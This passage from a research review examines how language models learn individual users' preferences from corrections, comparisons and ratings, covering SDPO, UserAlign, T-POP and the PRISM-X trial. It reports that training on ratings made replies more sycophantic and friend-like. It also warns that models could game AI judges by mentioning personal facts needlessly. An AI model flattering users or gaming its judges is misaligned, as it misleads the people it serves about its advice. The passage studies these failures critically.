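Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, change the model's weights instead, using whatever the user types next. Their method, SDPO, relies on the fact that a model can often improve a reply once it has read the user's reaction. The model writes a reply, $y$, to a conversation, $x$, and the user responds with a message, $o$. The same model then goes back over its reply with the user's message in the prompt. For each token (a word or part of a word), it compares the probability it gives the token now with the one it gave before:

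$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Training makes tokens with positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose Colin types "skip the sermon" after a reply that includes "you should really cut down". In invented numbers, the model gave "should" a probability of 40% when it wrote the reply, but gives it 10% with his message added to its input. The logarithm of 0.1/0.4 is −1.39, so training makes the word less likely. In the same reply, "raises" in "ibuprofen raises blood pressure" might go from 50% to 60%, which gives +0.18, so training makes it more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized both words.

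This only works if the model interprets his message correctly. If it takes "skip the sermon" to mean "be brief", it also becomes less likely to give the warning.

In the first personalization test, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, summarized posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the results. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

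The most useful baseline for Colin is the original model with a description of the user's preferences in its prompt. SDPO matched this baseline and sometimes beat it, so a user whose preference fits in a sentence can get much of the benefit by adding that sentence to the prompt.

The longest run lasted 1,500 interactions. It used Qwen3-8B as the learner and Claude Haiku 4.5 as both user and judge, because smaller models had been too unreliable in those roles. The run introduced three dislikes in turn, for 500 interactions each: emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and heavy formatting. For each one, the researchers used 256 prompts kept out of training to compare the current model with the version from just before that dislike was introduced. The model learned each preference and kept the earlier ones.

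This is good evidence that learning one preference needn't erase another, but the run was easy. All three preferences were tastes rather than values, and they never conflicted, since a reply can leave out emojis, praise and bullet points all at once. Colin, by contrast, wants candor without preaching, and in some replies the same sentence is both candid and preachy. The judge was also told to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy, so the win rates can't show whether the replies became less accurate.

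In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a few reusable style modules on feedback from simulated students and model critics. They then choose among these modules instead of training for each user.

### Ten choices that can't separate candor from length

Some methods ask the user to compare replies, which again means that one signal can have several meanings. Suppose Colin chooses between two replies about medicines ten times. Each time, one reply states the actual risk and is 100 words longer, while the other is short and vague. He picks the longer, frank reply all ten times.

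Let a reply score $a$ points for being frank and $b$ points for the extra 100 words. The difference between the replies is $a + b$ in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model gives his ten choices a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}}\right)^{10}$$

| Explanation | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of his ten choices | Chance that he picks a short, frank reply over a long, vague one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
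| Likes candor | 2 | 0 | 28% | 88% |
| Likes length | 0 | 2 | 28% | 12% |
| Likes both equally | 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% |
| Likes candor, dislikes length | 3 | −1 | 28% | 98% |

The ten choices give the learner information about the sum of $a$ and $b$ but not about either number alone. Many learners keep their weights small by penalizing $a^2 + b^2$. For a given sum, that penalty is lowest when $a$ and $b$ are equal. Such a learner would therefore settle on the third row and give length half the credit, even if Colin doesn't care about length.

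The last column shows which eleventh comparison would help. If Colin picks a short, frank reply over a long, vague one, the odds that he likes candor rather than length rise by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. If he picks a frank reply over a vague one of the same length, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.8, because a user who cares only about length would choose between them at random. Here too, ordinary use may rarely produce the more useful pair, so the learner may have to create it.

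### Learners that choose the next comparison

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for choosing useful pairs of replies for a user to compare. A language model writes a pool of replies, usually 20, to one question, and the user compares two at a time. UserAlign turns each reply into a list of numbers and assumes that the user weighs those numbers in a fixed but unknown way. After each choice, it discards every set of weights that would have favored the rejected reply. It then pairs the reply that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the most under any remaining weights. It stops when no other reply could win by more than a chosen margin.

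If UserAlign had Colin's ten choices and scored replies on candor and length, the remaining weights would be those where $a + b$ is at least zero. The reply it ranked highest would be long and frank. It would compare this reply with a short, frank one or a long, vague one, and either comparison would help separate the two explanations.

In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini played users based on brief character descriptions. For food questions, UserAlign's final choice beat a standard reply 98.7% of the time, after an average of 19 comparisons. When the pairs to compare were picked at random, the final choice won 90.0% of the time after 20 comparisons. A more cautious version of UserAlign, which allows for mistaken choices, won only 84.7% of the time and had not finished when the researchers stopped it at 199 comparisons.

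UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as consistent and noise-free. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences in short sessions. They tested the method on 960 people recruited online. Among those who followed their own tastes, the method's dinner suggestion beat the standard one 85.8% of the time after ten choices, compared with 76.7% for random pairs. For images, the rates after 20 choices were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The assumption therefore did no obvious harm in these sessions, which lasted about seven and a half minutes.

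But UserAlign treats each question separately. It helps Colin find a good answer without learning a standard it could apply to his next question, so he would have to start again.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, carry information from one question to the next. A separate model scores replies on several qualities. Each time the user chooses between two replies, subtracting the rejected reply's scores from the preferred reply's gives a direction. These directions, and all sums of positive multiples of them, form a cone. If the difference between two new replies' scores falls inside the cone, the method takes the user's preference as settled by earlier choices and skips the question.

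Suppose the qualities were frankness and brevity. Colin once chose a reply 2 points franker and 1 point less brief than the alternative, which gives the direction (2, −1). Another time he chose one 1 point less frank and 3 points briefer, which gives (−1, 3). If he weighs the two qualities consistently, brevity matters to him at most twice as much as frankness, and frankness at most three times as much as brevity.

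- A new reply that is 1 point better on both qualities wins under any such weights, so the method doesn't ask.
- A reply that is 1 point franker and 2 points less brief loses by 3 points if brevity counts double (1 − 4) and wins by 1 point if frankness counts triple (3 − 2). The method asks about this pair because his earlier choices leave it open.

Kimi-K3, a 2026 language model, simulated the user in the main tests. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the learned cone had a win rate of 60.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on the same number of choices. With a fixed cone, the rate was 59.2%, so learning the cone accounts for most of the small gain.

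To test personalization, Zhang and colleagues had three other language models take turns as user and judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the method beat its closest rival by 0.1 to 1.3 points. This shows that the method can adapt somewhat to different judges, but their judgments reflected language models' general standards for a good answer, not one person's standards.

The five qualities in these experiments were correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. None of them measures moralizing. If Colin kept rejecting answers that moralize, the cone would probably represent this as a preference for conciseness, the closest of the five.

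### How the assumptions compare with real teachers

| Method | Feedback in the main tests | What human teachers did |
|---|---|---|
| PAHF | Cooperative answers, and a correction after each mistake | In Cakmak and Thomaz's house task, 18 of 24 people stopped before they had ruled out every rival rule |
| SDPO | A brief, relevant comment on every reply, judged by a fixed standard | MacGlashan's participants praised or criticized the same step depending on what the dog had done before |
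| UserAlign | Choices that follow a fixed character description | Ouyang and Frank's participants mislabeled 6.6% of their own examples |
| Preference cone | One language model's choices, scored on five chosen qualities | Some of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants chose a panda as a near miss for a program that compared only colors |

The second row could cause problems for SDPO. The simulated user compared each reply with its profile and would have objected to a single preachy sentence. Colin, who is used to preachier replies, might respond to the same sentence with "much better, thanks", which could make the model more likely to write it again.

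### Contradictory feedback

If Colin chose the wrong reply 6.6% of the time, there would be a 73% chance of at least one mistake in 19 comparisons. UserAlign might then permanently discard his true weights, though it could still pick the same dinner using slightly different ones. If his choices rule out all possible weights, UserAlign uses the weights that fit his choices best overall. It did well in a simple food test with simulated users who made random mistakes.

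When deciding which questions to ask, the cone method ignores a new choice if every rule it has derived from earlier choices clearly contradicts it. This protects against careless clicks, but it also means the method ignores the first signs of a real change, such as Colin's wish for some nagging after his heart scare. The model is still trained on the ignored choices.

PAHF has no such protection. Liang and colleagues say it doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, so one confused correction could overwrite a good note. SDPO spreads its learning over many small updates, which should limit the damage from one mistake. But Kleine Buening and colleagues tested one clean reversal of preferences, not a user who goes back and forth.

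*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of contradictory feedback. It trains a small separate network to score text for one user and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It writes two replies at once, token by token. One follows its current estimate of the user's taste, and the other favors tokens that would reveal more about that taste. The user picks one, and the network updates. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting replies. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60.

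Qu and colleagues then reversed some of the user's choices at random.

| Share of choices reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| No training at all | 0.451 |

The T-POP paper concludes that the method tolerates moderate noise, but its table also shows that some of the improvement must come from something other than the user's choices. With half the choices reversed, the feedback is about as informative as a coin toss, yet more than three-quarters of the gain over no training remains. With 90% reversed, the network should have learned the opposite preference and scored below the untrained version, but it scored above it.

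Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error to handle, because they tend to cancel out. None of these tests included a user who consistently erred in the same direction, as Colin would if he marked down every reply that frightened him.

### Sparse feedback

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, show roughly how often people comment on replies. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million real ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, nearly 5% repeated one without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. So these users corrected the assistant far more often than they praised it, unlike the people who taught the simulated robot Sophie.

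When users don't correct PAHF, its mistakes last longer. In the example with seven mistakes, each change of mind led to only one mistake because the user corrected it at once. If Colin corrected only one mistake in ten, each change would lead to ten on average, and the total would rise from 7 to 25. UserAlign and T-POP need the user to keep answering, and a person who wants help with a sore knee may not make even five comparisons.

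SDPO can learn from ordinary conversation, but it learns little when the user changes the subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that an unrelated next message usually produces values of $A_i$ near zero, and occasionally slightly positive ones. If Colin gives up and asks about the weather, SDPO does not discourage the sermon and may make it slightly more likely.

Jin and colleagues address sparse feedback by pooling it across many users. When a user asks for a change, the method has a model rewrite the earlier reply, then trains on the rewrite as the preferred version. It also summarizes each user's past conversations in a short profile. Ten human raters preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

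The model gained 23.4 points with quality filters, but only 2.5 without them, on a test in which OpenAI's o3 judged replies from the user's point of view. The filters drop rewrites that a reward model scores below the original reply, and Jin and colleagues count feedback that goes against common expectations as a kind of noise. Filtering removes mistakes and abuse, but it could also remove feedback from someone with an unusual value. Training on 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users, which suggests that much of what the model learned was generally useful.

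### Feedback on clear cases only

People tend to teach with typical examples and leave out the borderline ones. UserAlign, T-POP and the cone method have an advantage here because they choose their own comparisons. They select pairs whose outcome they can't yet predict, so Colin doesn't have to think of borderline examples himself. They still need suitable replies to compare, and a way of representing replies that captures the difference that matters to him.

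PAHF asks a question only when its notes don't seem to cover a request, and notes about clear cases can seem to cover borderline ones. This happened to Kate on the second day. Once the assistant has noted that Colin wants to hear about side effects, it may not ask whether he wants to hear about one that affects 1 in 1,000 people. SDPO never asks questions, so it learns about borderline cases only when they come up and Colin reacts to them.

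Combining these methods might work better than using any one alone. For instance, an assistant could keep a readable note, look for a borderline case the note doesn't settle, and ask Colin about it once. These studies did not test that combination.

### What a simulated user can show

A simulation can show that a method works when the signals are good. PAHF can revise a note after a clear correction, and SDPO can add a third style preference without losing the first two. Failures in simulation are also informative. The version of PAHF that only asked questions got stuck on old preferences even with an honest and patient simulated user, so there is little reason to expect it to do better with real users.

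A success is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary people can teach their values, partly because the simulated user's preference has already been put into words. The researchers wrote "dislikes emojis" into its instructions and tested whether the learner could recover it. Colin may be unsure of his own standard. The assistant also can't gradually change a simulated user's preferences, because they stay fixed until the researchers rewrite the instructions. How much these differences matter depends on how far simulated users depart from real ones, which researchers can measure only with people.

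Researchers could make simulated users more realistic by basing them on experiments with human teachers. Such a user might comment on only one reply in ten, and only in clear cases, praise any reply that is better than last week's, and change its preferences without saying so. A method that still learned the right standard from that user would be a much stronger candidate for a trial with real people.

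## Trials with real users: does a model trained on your feedback suit you better

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested personalized models on the people whose ratings had trained them. The 530 participants, born in 52 countries, had rated replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. This time they compared four models, including one trained on their own ratings, without knowing which was which.

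PRISM had collected those ratings in live conversations. A participant typed an opening message, saw up to four replies from different language models, and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two more replies to rate at each turn. The original 1,500 participants gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 each. The replies came from 21 models available in 2023, all instructed to stay below 50 words.

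### Four models, compared blind

Three of the four models in the new trial were versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The fourth used either that model or a larger Llama.

- The **untuned model** was Llama as Meta released it.
- The **pooled model** had further training on all the PRISM ratings together and no information about who was asking.
- The **individual model** had further training on the same ratings, plus a learned personal code for each participant.
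- The **prompted model** was an untuned Llama with a text profile of the participant in its system prompt. Each participant got one of four versions at random. The Llama had 8 or 70 billion weights, and the profile held either demographics alone or demographics plus GPT-4o's summary of the person's ratings and stated wishes.

Training the individual model means making this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs of replies:

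$$-\left[\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_u) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(\Delta_0)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $\Delta_u$ is the score of the reply that user $u$ preferred minus the score of the reply they rejected, when the model has that user's code. $\Delta_0$ is the same difference when the model has the generic code for strangers. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. Suppose Colin and most other people like specific answers, but he is one of the few who mind being preached at. The generic part can train the shared weights to favor specific answers, so his personal code mainly has to represent his dislike of preaching.

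Each participant had conversations on four topics: anything they liked, something that represented their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered all but the last. For each topic, they typed one message, saw a reply from each of the four models, and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and made a hypothetical bid for a weekly subscription to each.

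### How much a person's own ratings added

The last three columns compare each model with the untuned one.

| Model | Share of first choices | Odds of being ranked best | Rating (0–100) | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 times | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

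People clearly preferred both tuned models to the untuned one. But the pooled model, which had no information about them, achieved about three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. Training on a person's own ratings added only a further 1.46 points on the 100-point scale. For comparison, ratings varied by about 22 points for reasons the statistical model doesn't explain. In the full rankings, the individual model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

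Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. In 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply at some point. The pooled model failed most often, and an error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues got the 1.46 figure by correcting statistically for these errors. When they instead dropped the affected trials, the gap was about 0.7 points, and when they dropped the affected participants, it was about 0.4. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The individual model's lead in first choices hardly changes under these checks, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

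A model trained on your ratings probably suits you better than an untuned model, but only slightly better, if at all, than one trained on everyone's ratings.

Participants also had trouble telling a reply that fitted them from one they liked. The opening reply that felt most personalized to them was also their favorite in 79.4% of trials. They picked the pooled model's reply as most personalized more often than the prompted model's, although only the prompted model had a profile of them. Colin may therefore feel that his assistant understands him only because it writes well.

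### When people discussed their values

The average hides a possible difference between topics. The table below adds up the published estimates for each one.

| Topic | Individual vs untuned | Pooled vs untuned | Gain from individual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | +3.7 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| Their values | +6.7 | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| Something controversial | +7.5 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +5.3 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

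This pattern would appear if individual tuning helped most where people disagree, because a pooled model can't satisfy both sides. However, the tuned models' advantages over the untuned model did not differ significantly between topics, so the pattern could be due to chance. The pattern is still a good reason to run a larger trial on controversial questions.

Even in the conversations about values, participants were judging which reply they preferred. Someone who talks to four models about immigration may prefer one because it was fair, because it agreed with them, or because it wrote more. A rating given after a few minutes of chat is weak evidence of what that person would stand by on reflection. Researchers could instead present cases that participants hadn't considered before and ask them how well each model's replies follow the guiding principles they wrote in 2023.

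### Longer and more flattering replies

First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the untuned model and 355 for the two tuned ones. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being a participant's first choice. At that rate, the individual model's 49 extra characters would give it 1.25 times the untuned model's odds, but it actually had 1.46 times those odds.

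When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the untuned one, but the pooled model lost much of its lead. The prompted model no longer did significantly worse in first choices and rankings. Its poor result therefore reflects its short replies more than its use of a text profile, and Colin, who likes short replies, might have liked it best.

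The tuned models' replies also differed in character. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade all the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, then estimated how much an extra point on each trait raised a person's rating, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
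| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products are rough estimates of how much each change contributed to the higher ratings. They rest on correlations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the increase. Specific answers account for the largest share, and most users would probably endorse that on reflection. But a little under half of the total comes from flattery and friendliness. Kirk and colleagues warn of a cycle in which training amplifies these traits and people reward them again, though a session of under an hour is too short to show where it leads.

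### Wishes that lasted two years

A personal model trained on old feedback is only useful if the person still wants the same things. When participants saw in 2025 what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

The 92.0% may be somewhat inflated, since people like to appear consistent and agreeing with one's own words takes no effort. When Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit the text, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways. One common type of edit added an exception to a rule or softened it. Among 20 groups of wishes, only the desire for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

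These results suggest that general wishes such as "be honest" are stable enough to learn from. They provide less evidence about how people apply such wishes to a particular case, such as which sentences Colin would count as preaching.

The participants also rated six ways of personalizing an AI for usefulness, control and comfort. The averages, out of 100, were:

| Source of information | Acceptability |
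|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

People thought chat history would be nearly as useful as their ratings (71 versus 74), but they felt it gave them much less control (58 versus 70). They had just spent most of an hour rating replies, which may have made rating seem more familiar and acceptable.

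### A simulated twin for every participant

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users. For each participant, they gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, stated wishes and description of their values, and told it to play that person. One version ranked the four models after reading the person's real conversations, and the other did so after holding its own conversations.

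| Who ranks the models | How often the top choice matches the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Twin that holds its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Twin that reads the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The same person, using their ratings instead of their ranking | 68.8% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because people did not always give their highest rating to the model they had just ranked first. The better twin closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, and the other closed about a sixth.

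Yet both twins reproduced the models' overall popularity almost exactly. One twin, given transcripts, swapped the two tuned models, but these were nearly tied. A simulator can do this without knowing anything about individuals. If most people like longer and more specific replies, a simulator that always picks those will get the average right and still miss Colin's particular preferences. Matching the average is also not very hard with only four models to rank.

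The order of the models also biased the twins. The twin that held its own conversations ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, although the order was random. Real participants ranked the model in each screen position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

The conversations also differed between simulated and real users. GPT-5.4 rated simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 10 for flattering the assistant, compared with 1.2 for real users. For natural writing, simulated users averaged 2.3 and real users 7.3. Simulated users tended to discuss safe subjects such as work–life balance, and only real users brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine. When real users became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to become more flattering as well, whereas with simulated users it tended to become less flattering.

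GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators may do better. But when methods have been tested only on simulated users, these results give some reason to trust how the methods rank on average, and much less to trust claims about how well they fit individuals.

### Newer models, judged by people

Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models than with the small Llama models they used. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested prompting with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They divided the job into three steps and had people check each one.

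Llama 3.3 70B first extracted facts about users from their past chats. The judges found problems with many more of these facts when the chats came from real people than when they were simulated. Of the doubtful facts, 53.9% were overgeneralizations. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French.

The second step was to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new question. The human judges considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the language models picked 40% to 60%.

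For the last step, the models received only facts that most of the human judges had found relevant. Even so, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than a generic reply. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, and two of the open models scored below neutral. So a better base model doesn't guarantee a large gain from a text profile.

This study has a different weakness from PRISM-X. Three hired annotators rated replies meant for other people, so they could tell whether a reply used a fact awkwardly, but not whether the user would have appreciated it. For example, Colin might value a short note about salt in a recipe even if an annotator would find the note intrusive.

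Language models gave the same replies higher scores than people did. Several open models favored replies that explicitly mentioned a personal fact, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the human judges were almost indifferent. A method tuned to score well with the model judges could learn to mention Colin's blood pressure everywhere without giving him better advice.

Some of the mistakes were easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the human judgments to flag unsupported facts, then sent the flagged facts back for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

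### Nine choices from a new user

PRISM-X tested people whose ratings had been part of the training data. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for people the model has never encountered. To learn to pick up preferences quickly, a 3-billion-weight Llama trained on many invented users, predicting each one's next choice from a few earlier ones. A new user's choices go into the prompt, so nobody has to train the model again.

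In the human trial, 50 people chose between two replies to each of nine questions. They then did the same for 11 more questions, with one reply tailored to their first nine choices. They preferred the tailored reply to one from the original Llama 68.2% of the time, and to one from a Llama trained on varied answers 72.3% of the time. Singh and colleagues summarize these results as 70%, compared with an average of 87% for synthetic users across three tasks. The researchers kept the replies similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so the length bias in PRISM-X is unlikely to explain the preference.

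But the 70% doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because the trial had no model trained on everyone's choices, like PRISM-X's pooled model. The tests with synthetic users included one. On the same kind of question, it won 72.4% of comparisons with the original Llama, and the personalized version won 82.6%. Since 50% would mean no difference, about two-thirds of the gain came from training that ignored who the user was, close to the three-quarters in PRISM-X.

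People can prefer a personalized reply even when it was written for somebody else. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between a generic reply and one personalized for a synthetic character whose preferences they didn't know. They picked the personalized reply 62% of the time. Tailoring seems to make some replies better for nearly everyone, so a preference for a personalized reply over a generic one doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the person judging it.

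Singh and colleagues also deliberately left out values. Their questions were about topics like travel, where reinforcing a user's biases would do little harm. The trial shows that nine choices can carry some information about tastes, but not whether nine would be enough for a standard like Colin's.

### Would more feedback or a better method help?

PRISM-X was a hard test for individual tuning. Each person had given about 46 ratings, all in one study two years before the trial. They rated short replies from models that are now obsolete, and without a personalized model to try, they couldn't find and correct its misunderstandings. A user who gave feedback every week could provide far more information.

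Some evidence suggests that more examples per user would help. In Singh's tests with synthetic users, the win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Better methods could also help. GPT-4o wrote the profiles in PRISM-X without any training in what to include. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains the summarizer together with a model that predicts the user's preferences from its summaries, so the summaries come to include whatever helps the prediction. With these summaries in the prompt, replies won 72% of comparisons with default GPT-4o. This comparison again has no pooled model, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the individual.

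There is also a limit to how much any method can gain, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the "room for personalization" in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. It is the difference between how consistent a person's choices are and how well a model of the whole group already predicts them. In a dataset where five people compared summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. If people are no more than 90% consistent, as Dong and colleagues think is probably the case, even perfect personalization would add only 3 to 9 percentage points.

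Synthetic users leave much more room for personalization to help. They are perfectly consistent, and in one dataset the majority's choice matched one user's only 33% of the time, which leaves 67 percentage points to gain. That could be part of why personalization looks so much better in simulations. Because the room for improvement varies between users, an average can also hide the people who would benefit most. If Colin's views on health warnings are unusual, he could gain a lot from a personal model even when the typical user gains almost nothing.

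Fitting a model more closely to one person can also make it worse at other things. Dong and colleagues took a model that scores replies and trained it further on individual preferences. With synthetic datasets that contained a lot of disagreement, its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. With the Reddit data, where there was little room to personalize, its performance stayed about the same. The experiments used an older generation of models, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

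PRISM-X, *FSPO* and *Re-Centering Humans* did not vary how much feedback real people gave, so they can't show whether the individual gain would grow with more feedback. A trial could randomly assign people to give 10, 50 or 250 ratings on questions where they disagree with each other, then compare each person's model with one trained on everyone's ratings. It could also have people judge a model trained on a stranger's ratings without telling them whose ratings it used. If Colin liked the stranger's model as much as his own, his ratings would have improved his model without teaching it anything about him.

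## Interviews and chat logs: the feedback people give in daily use

The participants in Kirk's trial rated replies because researchers asked them to. In daily use, Colin is rarely asked for ratings, so an assistant has to learn from whatever he happens to say. Interviews and chat logs show how much feedback people give, how useful it is, and who gives it.

### How often people give feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched for feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once. Dropping the offensive and non-English ones left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all.

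| Type of feedback | Colin's version | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Can I take ibuprofen, yes or no?" | 37 |
| Asks for something that was missing | "How much does it raise blood pressure?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and how to fix it | "No, I meant the gel, not the tablets" | 18 |
| Only points out a mistake | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

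Other counts vary widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset whose makers found feedback in about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found that the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them.

Much of the difference comes from which conversations researchers study and what they count as feedback. Most WildChat conversations contain only one user message, which leaves no room for feedback, but all 34 of Liu's had at least two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a rephrased question as feedback, while Jin and colleagues treat a substantially reworded one as a new request. Feedback also becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In Jin's analysis, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn retried the same request and included feedback,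 probably because people who already have what they want tend to leave.

### How everyday feedback falls short

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven came from technology companies and universities and used assistants for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly asked simpler questions. The researchers compared their habits with four marks of good feedback from research on education:

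- **It refers to the goal.** When a conversation went off course, participants often restarted it, which discarded everything they had explained about the goal.
- **It is actionable.** Many gave instructions such as "Improve the flow", or simply sent the same prompt again.
- **It is clearly put.** One participant said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".
- **It builds over time.** One person stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Another abandoned a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

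Colin's "Tell me the risk, skip the sermon" does well on the first three marks. It fails the fourth if he says it once and gives up when the next reply is still preachy. The less experienced participants were especially likely to give up, and several hadn't known they could correct the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues explain these habits using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a cooperative conversation try to be relevant, truthful, clear and informative enough. They describe four barriers to good feedback. In each, a failure by the assistant makes the user less cooperative too.

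| Barrier | What the assistant does | How the user responds |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Restarts, or does the job alone |
| Verifiability | Makes things up | Skips the checking and goes by a general impression |
| Communication | Apologizes, asks nothing and repeats its answer | Gives vague instructions |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Writes "try again" |

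They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface for GPT-4o, to lower these barriers. Users could attach comments to highlighted passages, undo a step, compare two versions side by side or ask for an explanation of a reply. They could also open a panel in which the model asked questions until a vague reaction became a specific instruction.

Twenty people each wrote two pieces that drew on their own experience, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes with each tool.

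| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Actionable feedback | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly put feedback | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Rating of the finished text (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 (not a significant difference) |

Part of the problem is the chat window, since the same people gave better feedback when they had better tools. But the researchers used message length to measure whether feedback built over time, and a long message doesn't show that someone continued a lesson over several rounds. The writers didn't find their texts noticeably better for the extra effort, and nine of the 20 felt they still had to find the right feedback themselves. The study also didn't test whether the assistant remembered anything for the next task.

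### "No, not like that"

Suppose Colin's brother, who smokes, has skipped a lung screening, and Colin asks the assistant to write to him about it. The draft is eight sentences long and rather formal. It says that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and then that his brother owes it to his children to quit. Colin types "No, not like that."

| What he might mean | Taste or value? | His answer to "What would you change first?" |
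|---|---|---|
| The message is too long | Taste | "Cut it in half" |
| It sounds too formal | Taste | "Make it sound like me" |
| It shouldn't tell his brother how to live | Value | "Lose the bit about his kids" |
| It shouldn't bring up cancer | Possibly a value, and a limit on his candor | "Don't mention cancer" |
| He wanted notes for a phone call | Neither, the assistant misunderstood the task | "I'm going to ring him" |

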